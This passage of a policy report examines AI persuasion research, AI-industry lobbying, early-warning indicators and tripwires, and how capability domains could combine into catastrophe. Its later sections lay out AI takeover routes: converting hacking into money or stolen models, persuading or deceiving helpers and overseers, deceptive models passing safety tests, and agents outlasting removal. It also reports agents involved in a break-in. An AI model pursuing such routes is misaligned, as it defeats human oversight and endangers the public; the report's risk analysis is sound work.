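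AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the methods that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. A campaign against an AI law might therefore only need to get existing opponents to write to lawmakers, who might mistake the letters for a change in public opinion.

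### How long the change lasts

Most of the immediate change in opinion fades. The table shows the share that remained when researchers asked again. The US election figure comes from News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | One month | About a third |
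| Chen, Kalla and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Five to ten months | 14% |

In one study, the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after ten months, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. If each AI conversation lowered support for an AI law by 12.9 points, a campaign would have to reach 31% of a country's adults to lower average support by four points. Ten months later, the national shift would be only about 0.6 points, so the campaign would need to keep having those conversations to hold opinion down for a year.

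A short-lived persuasive effect can still be enough if it is well timed. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first. Opponents of a bill close to lapsing need to weaken support for only a few weeks, after which its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Getting people to listen

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with the AI. A real campaign must first get voters' attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues included the cost of doing so and estimated that an AI chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they thought ordinary methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising and cannot easily get millions of people to chat with an AI about immigration. Newer models should have lowered the cost per voter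 since then, without making people any more willing to take part.

Companies that run popular chatbots don't have to find an audience, because people already come to them with questions. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, AISI found that 32% of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that companies could influence public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A company could do this even if every campaign had equal access to its models. The first premise is therefore more plausible for a slant in a widely used assistant than for a campaign that has to find its own audience.

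People may also become more resistant to AI persuasion. Labels that identify a message as AI-written have done little to reduce its effect, but two 2026 trials, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that people changed their minds less if they knew beforehand that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them.

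Opposing campaigns can also offset each other. If both sides use equally good AI and reach the same people, average opinion may hardly move. This is less reassuring for warnings than for elections, which produce a winner even when the campaigns are evenly matched. A legislature that cannot agree leaves the law as it is, so a stalemate is enough for people who want delay. Passing new safeguards takes a majority, and in the US Senate usually 60 of 100 votes.

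### Campaigns about AI regulation

There is good evidence for the parts of the second premise about motive and money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, their executives and investors gave to political groups before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports that there are also super PACs on the other side of the debate.

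The clearest example is Alex Bores's campaign for a seat in New York. The two main networks of AI super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primary elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature. Bores lost in June but said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

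The money's effect elsewhere is less clear. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. But the Democrats took Congress that month, so many of those candidates might have lost anyway.

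None of this shows that anyone has used AI persuasion in the fight over AI policy. Spending records list amounts and recipients, but they would look much the same whether people or chatbots talked to voters. Using it would be a small step, though, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. At $48 to $74 per voter, the $50.7 million spent in the primaries would persuade between 690,000 and 1.06 million people, if enough people were willing to talk to chatbots.

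An AI acting for itself would probably try to persuade the people overseeing it before it tried to persuade the public. METR found no sign that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had planned to mislead staff. But an agent that wanted to keep running would have had to persuade only the few people at OpenAI handling the June alert, and to delay them for only two weeks.

### Whether doubt leads to delay

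The third premise does not depend on AI, because organised campaigns to create doubt have slowed governments before. In January 1954, American tobacco companies responded to research linking smoking with cancer by publishing *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. It questioned the evidence and promised more research. An executive at one of the companies wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General's report on smoking came out in 1964, and warnings appeared on cigarette packets in 1966.

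Nobody can tell how much sooner the warnings would have come without the campaign, because many people enjoyed smoking and the government earned tax from it, which could also have delayed them. But even a tenth of those 12 years would be longer than the roughly 13-month warning interval for cyber offence. In the race between attack and defence described earlier, each month that defenders start late brings the threshold about 20 days nearer.

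Warnings about AI may be easier to cast doubt on than the evidence about smoking was. Investigators often cannot show that AI was involved in an attack, and many of the known incidents began in faulty tests, so critics can offer innocent explanations that are partly true. But companies can act without public agreement, as Anthropic did when it suspended its hacking tests, so persuasion is most dangerous to safeguards that need a law or a public budget, such as stockpiles and mandatory incident reports.

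### The dispute over tracking persuasion

Developers and regulators disagree about whether to test models for persuasion before release. OpenAI did so until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The company said it would instead address the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework is for severe harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. It still has no threshold for persuasion, though the company's separate governance framework covers the risk.

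OpenAI's earlier persuasion tests were weak. Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticised the company for basing its o1 model's "medium" risk rating mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive its messages were. These judgements rarely match how much a message changes anyone's mind.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The company said it was building on its research into how AI manipulates people, and it used early results from Akbulut and colleagues' experiments in its safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

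The EU code of practice covers manipulation of both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers because of the danger to democracy and fundamental rights. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's rules define manipulation mainly by the harm that results. They prefer to measure a model's tactics as well as the harm, because a developer can observe tactics before release but cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment.

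The fading effects support OpenAI's view that persuasion is seldom sudden or permanent. But the company's methods work only on models it runs itself, and a campaign could repeat what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did with a small open-weight model. OpenAI also considers each harm separately when deciding which to track. Public opinion might recover from a few months of doubt, but the result would be irreversible if a biological threshold were crossed in the meantime. That is a good reason to keep measuring persuasion, though a single pass mark would be hard to justify when the results differ so much between topics and countries.

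### AI that helps people understand a warning

The same abilities could make warnings more effective. In an AISI study, people who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, to almost the same extent as people who searched the web. After an incident, a chatbot could explain to people who would never read a technical report what a software flaw is, or why an agent's message board matters.

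AI can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold. In an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), some participants discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-5.2 for three rounds, while others discussed a neutral topic with it. Dialogues about a conspiracy theory reduce belief in it, but earlier experiments found that they stop working when the AI is not allowed to present evidence against the theory, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). This is encouraging for real warnings, because they have evidence behind them. But the same paper found that the dialogues did not give people a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones, so they would need help again with the next rumour.

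People are also bad at noticing when the AI is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt it had made things up. How well a chatbot explains a warning therefore depends largely on its developer, which may have an interest in the answer. For example, anyone who asked ChatGPT about the Hugging Face break-in was using a product of OpenAI, the company whose agents had carried it out.

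## Which domain to watch as an early indicator

A campaign that delays the response to a warning does less damage if the warning comes early. People could get earlier warning by watching a bellwether, a domain where progress usually comes before progress elsewhere. To be useful, a bellwether must lead the other domains by a fairly constant margin. Testers must be able to measure it often and cheaply, and developers must find it hard to change the score without changing the ability behind it.

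A tripwire, such as OpenAI's Critical level, is a level of capability at which somebody has committed to take a set action. A rise in capability in a bellwether domain only changes the forecast for other domains, and people must then decide whether to start preparing.

### Long leads and steady leads

Suppose a defence against biological weapons takes nine months to prepare, and cyber offence reaches a certain marker 12 months before biology on average. That leaves three months to spare, but the actual lead could be shorter. If the lead follows a normal distribution, the chance that it is long enough is:

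Φ((average lead − 9) / standard deviation)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Average lead | Standard deviation 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 18 months | 99.9% | 93% | 77% |

An average lead of 12 months with a standard deviation of three is safer than one of 18 months with a standard deviation of 12. If the average lead and the standard deviation are both 12 months, there is a 16% chance that biology moves first.

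The lead varies less if the dates for the two domains are positively correlated. If each date has a standard deviation of six months and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard deviation of the lead is 6 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)) months. That is 8.5 months if the dates are independent and 4.6 months if their correlation is 0.71, the figure for test scores used earlier. The higher correlation raises the chance that a 12-month average lead is long enough from 64% to 74%.

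Faster AI progress also shortens a lead. At the faster of the two rates of cyber progress used earlier, a 14-month lead would shrink to less than nine months, which is too short to prepare this defence.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | Moves early? | Steady lead? | Quick and cheap to measure? | Hard to distort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Sometimes | No | Yes | Partly, since developers can withhold scores |
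| Biological knowledge | Yes, models have already passed the tests | Unknown | Yes | Partly, since a model that refuses to answer scores low |
| Mathematics | Yes | Unknown | Yes, where a computer can check the proof | Partly, since developers can concentrate on maths |
| Software and AI research | Yes | Perhaps, for cyber and autonomy | Short tasks only | No, since developers train for it |

Cyber tests give clear results, and real attacks have already made people take them seriously. But cyber has not always come first in OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI's models reached Critical first in cybersecurity but High first in biology, and anyone who had waited for a High cyber rating as a warning about biology would have been seven months late. OpenAI's choice of levels may explain some of this.

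Tests of biological knowledge did give a signal. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that its o3 and o4-mini models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which OpenAI thought might be "a leading indicator of future developments". About three months later, OpenAI treated a model as High capability in biology. That is enough time to adapt a filter but not to build a stockpile. The tests are a weaker guide to hands-on ability, since novices using models from mid-2025 did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without AI. Models have already passed the expert level on the tests, so higher scores on the same questions will not show when models start to help novices with those tasks.

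In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. In 2024, models could solve almost no problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in maths, in 88 hours.

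Patel's argument depends on the view that much of AI research is like the maths AI does best, which rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of maths. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and have made most of their progress without much new theory.

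That is a reasonable case for watching maths to predict AI research, but it doesn't extend easily to laboratory work or persuasion, where no computer can check the result. Even within maths, AI may stay strong on some problems and weak on others for a long time, as the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested in an interview with Epoch AI. Someone who watched only maths might also have missed the jump in cyber capabilities that came with Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's earlier models had been unexceptional at advanced maths.

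In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues for directly watching how well AI can do AI research. Karnofsky expects AI to become good at this before other kinds of research, because developers want the skill for themselves, experiments give quick feedback and little of the work is physical. AI's performance at this research would also show whether AI systems can work together on long projects and deal with unexpected problems, which a system acting against its owners would have to do.

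This indicator is already changing. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. But faster AI research also speeds up progress in the other domains. If biology were 12 months behind and all AI progress then doubled in speed, the gap would shrink to six months.

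Experts interpret the same signs very differently. METR (2025) found significant disagreement about what scores on AI research tasks imply, with some expecting automated research to transform the economy and others doubting it. Experts still disagreed widely more than a year later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

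### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Karnofsky wanted tripwires for "if-then commitments", under which a company would delay a model if its safeguards were not ready. Rules like these are at the core of developers' safety frameworks. In his proposal, each tripwire should be an AI ability that could plausibly lead to very large damage, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because people can adopt easy ones at once. Karnofsky paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run in practice.

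| Domain | Tripwire: AI that can... | Limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Advise a non-expert well enough to give a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | Amateurs attempt safe tasks of similar difficulty |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Raise several modest state programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
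| Cyber offence | Raise a modest state programme to the level of the best intelligence services | Such operators attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Cyber offence | Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable new flaws or exploits | Researchers measure how much faster they find them |
| Persuasion | Greatly increase the number of people persuaded per dollar | Professionals try to beat the best existing campaigns |
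| Autonomous operation | Do all the work of a top AI research team at similar cost, or greatly speed up AI progress | AI does real research tasks; developers look for faster progress |

Some of these tripwires also serve as early signs of other capabilities. Karnofsky left out separate tripwires for robotics and surveillance research, partly because AI research should give early warning of both. The persuasion tripwire is meant partly as a sign that more extreme abilities may be coming, such as talking a developer's staff into removing the AI's safeguards.

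By 2026, AI had probably crossed the second cyber tripwire, since defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws. The persuasion tripwire looked further off, because earlier estimates of cost per voter made AI at most about twice as cost-effective as ordinary campaigning, though newer models are more persuasive. People could dispute both judgments, because the tripwires rely on words such as "greatly". Karnofsky also had a personal interest in how companies set these tripwires. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

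### Methods from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies rarely rely on one sign. During the Cold War, American analysts developed lists of things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops or building up equipment. This method is called indications and warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies it to AI. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

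The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual loss of alignment. A scale runs from Level 0, with no indications anywhere, to Level 5, where control has broken down. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says that people can still reverse the problem at Level 3 but may be losing that ability at Level 4.

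In August 2026, IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside research. That rating is open to question because IST found three indicators together in the case AISI reported, and the scale lists three or more in a single case under Level 4. The scale does not make clear whether this is enough for Level 4 or must come with other features, such as widespread incidents and measurable harm, so two careful analysts could rate the same event two levels apart.

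Waiting for a clearer sign is also risky. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planners who count on unambiguous warning can be disastrously surprised. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly argue that dangerous AI systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. Their list covers only loss of control, so biology and cyber misuse would need separate lists.

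### What experts expect

The largest recent survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranks AI risks by severity. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers.

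| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

When asked for their three biggest concerns, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Disinformation and influence came third, at 22.1%.

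These answers are of little help in choosing an early indicator, because two risks can be equally likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 even if one would probably arrive in 2027 and the other in 2029. The study also groups biological weapons with cyberattacks, and its "dangerous capabilities" include hacking, weapons development, persuasion and self-replication.

An earlier survey by the AI Digest came closer to asking about order. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people took part, and the questions included whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of four domains during 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

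| Domain | Rise in rating | Forecast chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |
| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |

The forecasters thought persuasion was more likely than biology to reach High, but biology reached it. According to Epoch AI, the forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the result, was 0.26 for the three questions with a result. Lower scores are better, so this was slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

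Three questions are too few to judge forecasters by, and the biology result is debatable. Binksmith and colleagues, who ran the survey, had expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI changed its definitions in April 2025. Still, most of the biological risk experts described earlier made a similar mistake, expecting AI to match top virologists only after 2030.

Choosing different forecasters may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records did about equally well.

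### Blind spots and distorted scores

Testers may choose an early indicator because it is easy to measure, then neglect domains where danger is harder to see. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a dangerous advance in biology next year, and that a rise in cyber capabilities would give advance warning of half of such advances. Even if there were never false alarms, the absence of a warning would lower the chance only to about 11%. A rise in cyber capabilities is therefore a reason to prepare for danger in biology, but not seeing one is a poor reason to stop testing biology directly.

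Training can also distort the indicator. Epoch AI notes that many companies tune their models to do well on SWE-bench Verified, a popular software test, and that some people's job is to raise the score. If the score rises without much change in real ability, the indicator gives its warning too early and people may stop trusting it.

Developers may also have reasons to keep a score low or unpublished. Many forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles. But the best published score reached 82% by the end of 2025, above the median forecast of 62%. Developers would be more tempted to hold a score down or withhold it if it were also a tripwire, because a high result would then oblige them to pay for safeguards or delay a release.

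Limit evals are harder to distort because they closely resemble the dangerous task, but they are slow. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks. Testers could run quick tests on every new model and an occasional limit eval to check that the quick tests' scores still track real ability. Outside testers who keep their questions secret would make it harder for developers to train for the quick tests.

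## Whether the first domain to close decides the outcome

Testers with limited time would do best to concentrate on the domain that will close first, if that closing settles what happens in the others. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The four domains close at different times.
2. One closing is enough for irreversible harm, or it gives somebody the means to close the other domains.
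3. The response cannot catch up before that happens.

The earliest closing date would then be the real deadline for every safeguard, even in domains that seem to have years left.

The claim that domains close at different times matters least to the argument, because the deadline would be the same if all four closed together. OpenAI's ratings give the claim some support, since GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity while still at High in biology. The argument therefore depends on what one closing makes possible and how quickly people can respond.

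### Superpowers and crucial capabilities

The idea that one ability can produce the rest comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI could use to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI good enough at improving itself could develop the other five. It could get computers and money by hacking, and human helpers by manipulating people. Bostrom thinks one willing accomplice would probably be enough for it to complete its secret preparations.

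Bostrom's claim applies only to superpowers, which *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, describes as abilities that substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. That is a much higher bar than a closing threshold. Bostrom also says that a partial set of abilities can grow into a full set when the AI faces no intelligent opposition, but a real AI would face companies, governments and other AI systems.

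Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted by the reading group, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that preceded human dominance. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect.

Kaj Sotala argued in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that an AI could be dangerous without being superhuman at everything, if it had certain "crucial capabilities". Sotala's examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which correspond to the persuasion, cyber and biology domains. How capable the AI would have to be depends on the world's defences, as does the threshold at which a domain closes.

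Sotala also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for one that is enough for complete world domination, from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. One crucial capability could plausibly give an AI a major strategic advantage without a decisive one.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a risk model disjunctive if any one of several conditions can cause the disaster, and conjunctive if all of them must hold together. The argument that the first domain to close decides the outcome is disjunctive, but it can still hold under a conjunctive model if one ability quickly leads to the others.

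### The time it takes to convert one ability into another

Suppose AI has passed the closing threshold in domain A, and that using this ability to pass the threshold in domain B takes C months. Domain B then closes at:

The earlier of T(B) and T(A) + C

In this report's invented timeline, cyber offence closes at month 18, autonomous operation at month 20 and persuasion at month 30. If a takeover requires all four domains, the deadline is month 30. But if an AI could use its hacking ability to close persuasion in six months, the deadline would be month 24. If it could close both autonomous operation and persuasion in one month, the deadline would be month 19. If closing persuasion this way took a year or more, the deadline would still be month 30.

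When several abilities are required, the first domain to close sets the deadline only if conversion is almost immediate. Otherwise, the deadline may fall anywhere between the first closing and the last.

### Four routes between domains

Cyber offence seems the easiest ability to convert into other kinds of power. Human hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, far more than an AI would need to rent computers or hire people. Spending stolen cryptocurrency is harder than stealing it, because investigators can follow it on public ledgers and exchanges can freeze it. Money also gives an AI power only while people accept it. In the reading group, one participant worried about an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth, and another replied that people would sooner shut the stock markets and make buyers sign paper forms in person than let that happen.

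Stealing an advanced AI model could be quicker, since the thief would get all the model's skills at once. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in 2026 failed to steal a model, but a more capable attacker might succeed. Hacking could also let an AI act in the physical world. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that a software update could be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. It thinks existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly.

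An AI that can persuade people can recruit helpers, but not necessarily skilled ones. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with access to AI seldom completed the core tasks, so persuading a random stranger to help would not close the biology domain. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and thousands of followers, including trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed. An AI might do better by deceiving or paying several specialists who each saw only a harmless part of the work, but this would take time, and any of them could become suspicious.

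Autonomous AI agents that nobody can shut down could wait for a better opportunity, and many copies could make attempts at the same time. Each extra attempt might help less than an independent one would, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Waiting also gives defenders time to get better AI. At the pace AISI reported in February, an agent still running the same model after a year would face defenders whose AI had a hacking time horizon almost six times as long as its own. The agent could switch to a newer open-weight model, but that model might not share its aims.

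Biological harm can make other domains close sooner by weakening the people who defend them, even though it gives an attacker no new skill. In May 2021, criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service while it was still dealing with COVID-19. Sotala describes a similar process on a larger scale, in which one catastrophe disrupts institutions and makes coordination harder, so a later AI failure does more damage. Biological harm could also hurt an AI that relied on people to run power stations and make chips, which would matter to an AI with long-term aims but might not matter to a terrorist.

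AI research ability harms nobody directly, but it may be the quickest to turn into other dangerous abilities. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* accepts that dangerous abilities may arrive separately, which could give people time to study each one. But it describes AI research ability as an amplifier, because a system that has it can improve its own weak points. Such a system would still need computers and time for experiments, and equipment or people for physical work. OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, so by OpenAI's standards that model could not yet improve itself this way.

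### The case for the last ability to arrive

The best objection is that an AI would need several abilities at once to take over the world, so the timing would depend on the last one to arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that loss of control would require a range of advanced capabilities, though experts disagree about which combination is needed and how advanced the capabilities must be. Uuk and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that focuses on systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan and act on plans, and an understanding of their strategic situation.

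TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards an AI takeover, counts the capabilities that each of four possible routes requires. Its list of capabilities, taken from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), includes hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and the ability to spread. A takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven, and one through persuasion requires six. Collusion between AI systems in powerful positions requires three, and self-improvement requires only one, AI development.

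These counts are rough. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the campaign groups' own announcement of the site, acknowledges that researchers have given such scenarios little serious study and do not know where the danger levels lie. Still, the counts show why one domain closing would usually not be enough. An AI that could hack anything but could not make long plans might do enormous damage without gaining lasting control.

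Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, set a stricter test in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, asking what an AI would need to cause human extinction. His team concluded that it would have to do all of the following:

- adopt extinction as a goal
- control the physical systems that create the threat
- persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- keep going without people to support it

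Vermeer considers a pandemic a plausible but difficult route to human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry in developing the abilities it still lacked. If so, the last ability it develops determines when extinction happens, but the outcome is decided earlier, when people lose the power to stop the AI.

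The objection is also weaker if a plan requires only ordinary ability in some domains. Human fraudsters, for example, persuade individuals to accept packages every day. An AI might therefore need to pass the closing threshold in only one or two domains and be competent in the rest. The plan would become possible once the last required ability was good enough for its part, which could be well before the last domain closed.

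### What a human attacker supplies

Misuse for mass harm needs fewer AI abilities than a takeover because a person supplies the rest. A terrorist already has a motive, a body, some money and the ability to make plans, so AI may only have to provide the expertise the terrorist lacks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes weapons misuse as a direct path from a capable model, through a human attacker, to the release of a weapon. For this kind of harm, the first-to-close argument is sound if biology closes first, because nobody could undo the deaths and the attacker would not need AI abilities in any other domain.

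Abilities in other domains can still make such an attack easier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a model with expert weapons knowledge could be more dangerous if it were also persuasive. A deceptive model might pass its safety tests and reach the public without adequate safeguards. The threshold in biology may therefore depend partly on progress in other domains, even though one domain is enough to cause the harm.

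A small group trying to seize power falls between a terrorist and an AI acting alone. It has human planners and perhaps official authority, but unlike a terrorist, it must keep the power it takes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how such a group could use AI for weapons, hacking, strategy and propaganda. Exclusive access to advanced AI would make this much easier, because opponents would have nothing comparable. The number of domains the group needs depends on what it already controls. A head of state might need AI mainly to replace soldiers who would refuse orders, while a company's chief executive could use AI to build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on.

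An AI that nobody is helping would probably need several abilities to gain lasting control. An AI whose developers gave it authority could get some of those abilities from people. Sotala gives the example of a company that follows its AI adviser's recommendations until the AI is effectively in charge. That AI would already have money, staff and computers, so it would not need to get them by hacking.

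### A first closing that people survive

The first domain to close might also serve as a warning that keeps the others from closing. If a cyberattack shut down payments and power for weeks, governments might restrict AI development before biology or autonomous operation closed. People can rebuild most computer systems, and investigators have a reasonable chance of finding out whether AI was involved.

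Competition between AI systems could make a survivable disaster more likely. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over if it acts now and a 50% chance if it prepares for a year without interference, but there is an 85% chance that a rival will act during that year and ruin its plan. Waiting then gives it only a 7.5% chance of success, so it would do better to act now, though it would probably fail. Sotala describes a world in which several such systems cause catastrophic damage before people contain them.

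Surviving the first domain's closing helps with the others only if society can still respond. In the invented timeline, biology closes at month 16. Suppose an attack that month starts a pandemic and persuades governments to build defences in the other three domains, and that the work takes six months with full staff and money. The defences would be ready at month 22, too late for cyber and autonomy but in time for persuasion. If the pandemic took up two-thirds of both, the work would take 18 months and finish too late for all three domains.

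AI progress might not slow down during an AI-assisted pandemic. In 2020, while COVID-19 closed offices around the world, OpenAI published GPT-3 and DeepMind's AlphaFold made a major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. A worse pandemic could disrupt chip factories and data centres, which would delay the closing of the other domains. Governments could also order AI companies to stop. They can act quickly when they agree on the cause of a disaster, as they did when they closed schools and borders within weeks in early 2020, but they might not agree for years on the cause of an AI-assisted pandemic.

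The order in which the domains close matters, as well as the date when the first one closes. People would probably be better able to protect themselves against a biological attack after a cyber disaster than to protect their computers after a pandemic.

### Different actors with different abilities

The argument can also fail if the actor that benefits when one domain closes is unable or unwilling to use that advantage in another. A criminal gang that can break into any bank has little reason to start a pandemic, and a terrorist group with a pathogen may not know how to run a network of AI agents. A company whose model is far ahead in hacking might use it to repair software.

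The US monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a partial precedent. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, and prominent people including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann urged it to threaten or launch an attack. It did neither, and the Soviet Union caught up. Bostrom cautions that an AI might not have people's reasons for restraint, such as distrust among conspirators or an unwillingness to gamble everything.

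The separation between actors is less reassuring for general-purpose models than it was for nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a model for its hacking skill also gets its knowledge of biology, and publishing a model's weights gives every user both. Criminals can also buy what they lack, as they already do with stolen passwords. Different aims still offer some protection, but one person with the ability and the intent is enough to cause a catastrophe, and more people gain the ability as models spread.

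The answers below assume that AI has passed the closing threshold in one domain only.

| Domain that closes | Is it enough alone? | Does it help close other domains? | Would it serve as a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Perhaps for mass harm; probably not for lasting control | Yes, quickly if attackers steal a capable model, more slowly through money | Yes, if people can restore essential systems |
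| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes for mass death from a pathogen; probably not for extinction or lasting control | Indirectly, by weakening defenders | Poorly, because the cause may stay unclear and the response may exhaust society |
| Persuasion | Probably not, unless it wins over people who control weapons or governments | Yes, through helpers and delay, but skilled helpers are harder to get | Poorly, because people may not notice that AI has misled them |
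| Autonomous operation | Not for immediate mass harm; perhaps for lasting control if agents can outlast every attempt to remove them | Yes, by giving agents time and numbers, though not the skills they lack | Yes, if agents act openly while people can still defend the other domains |
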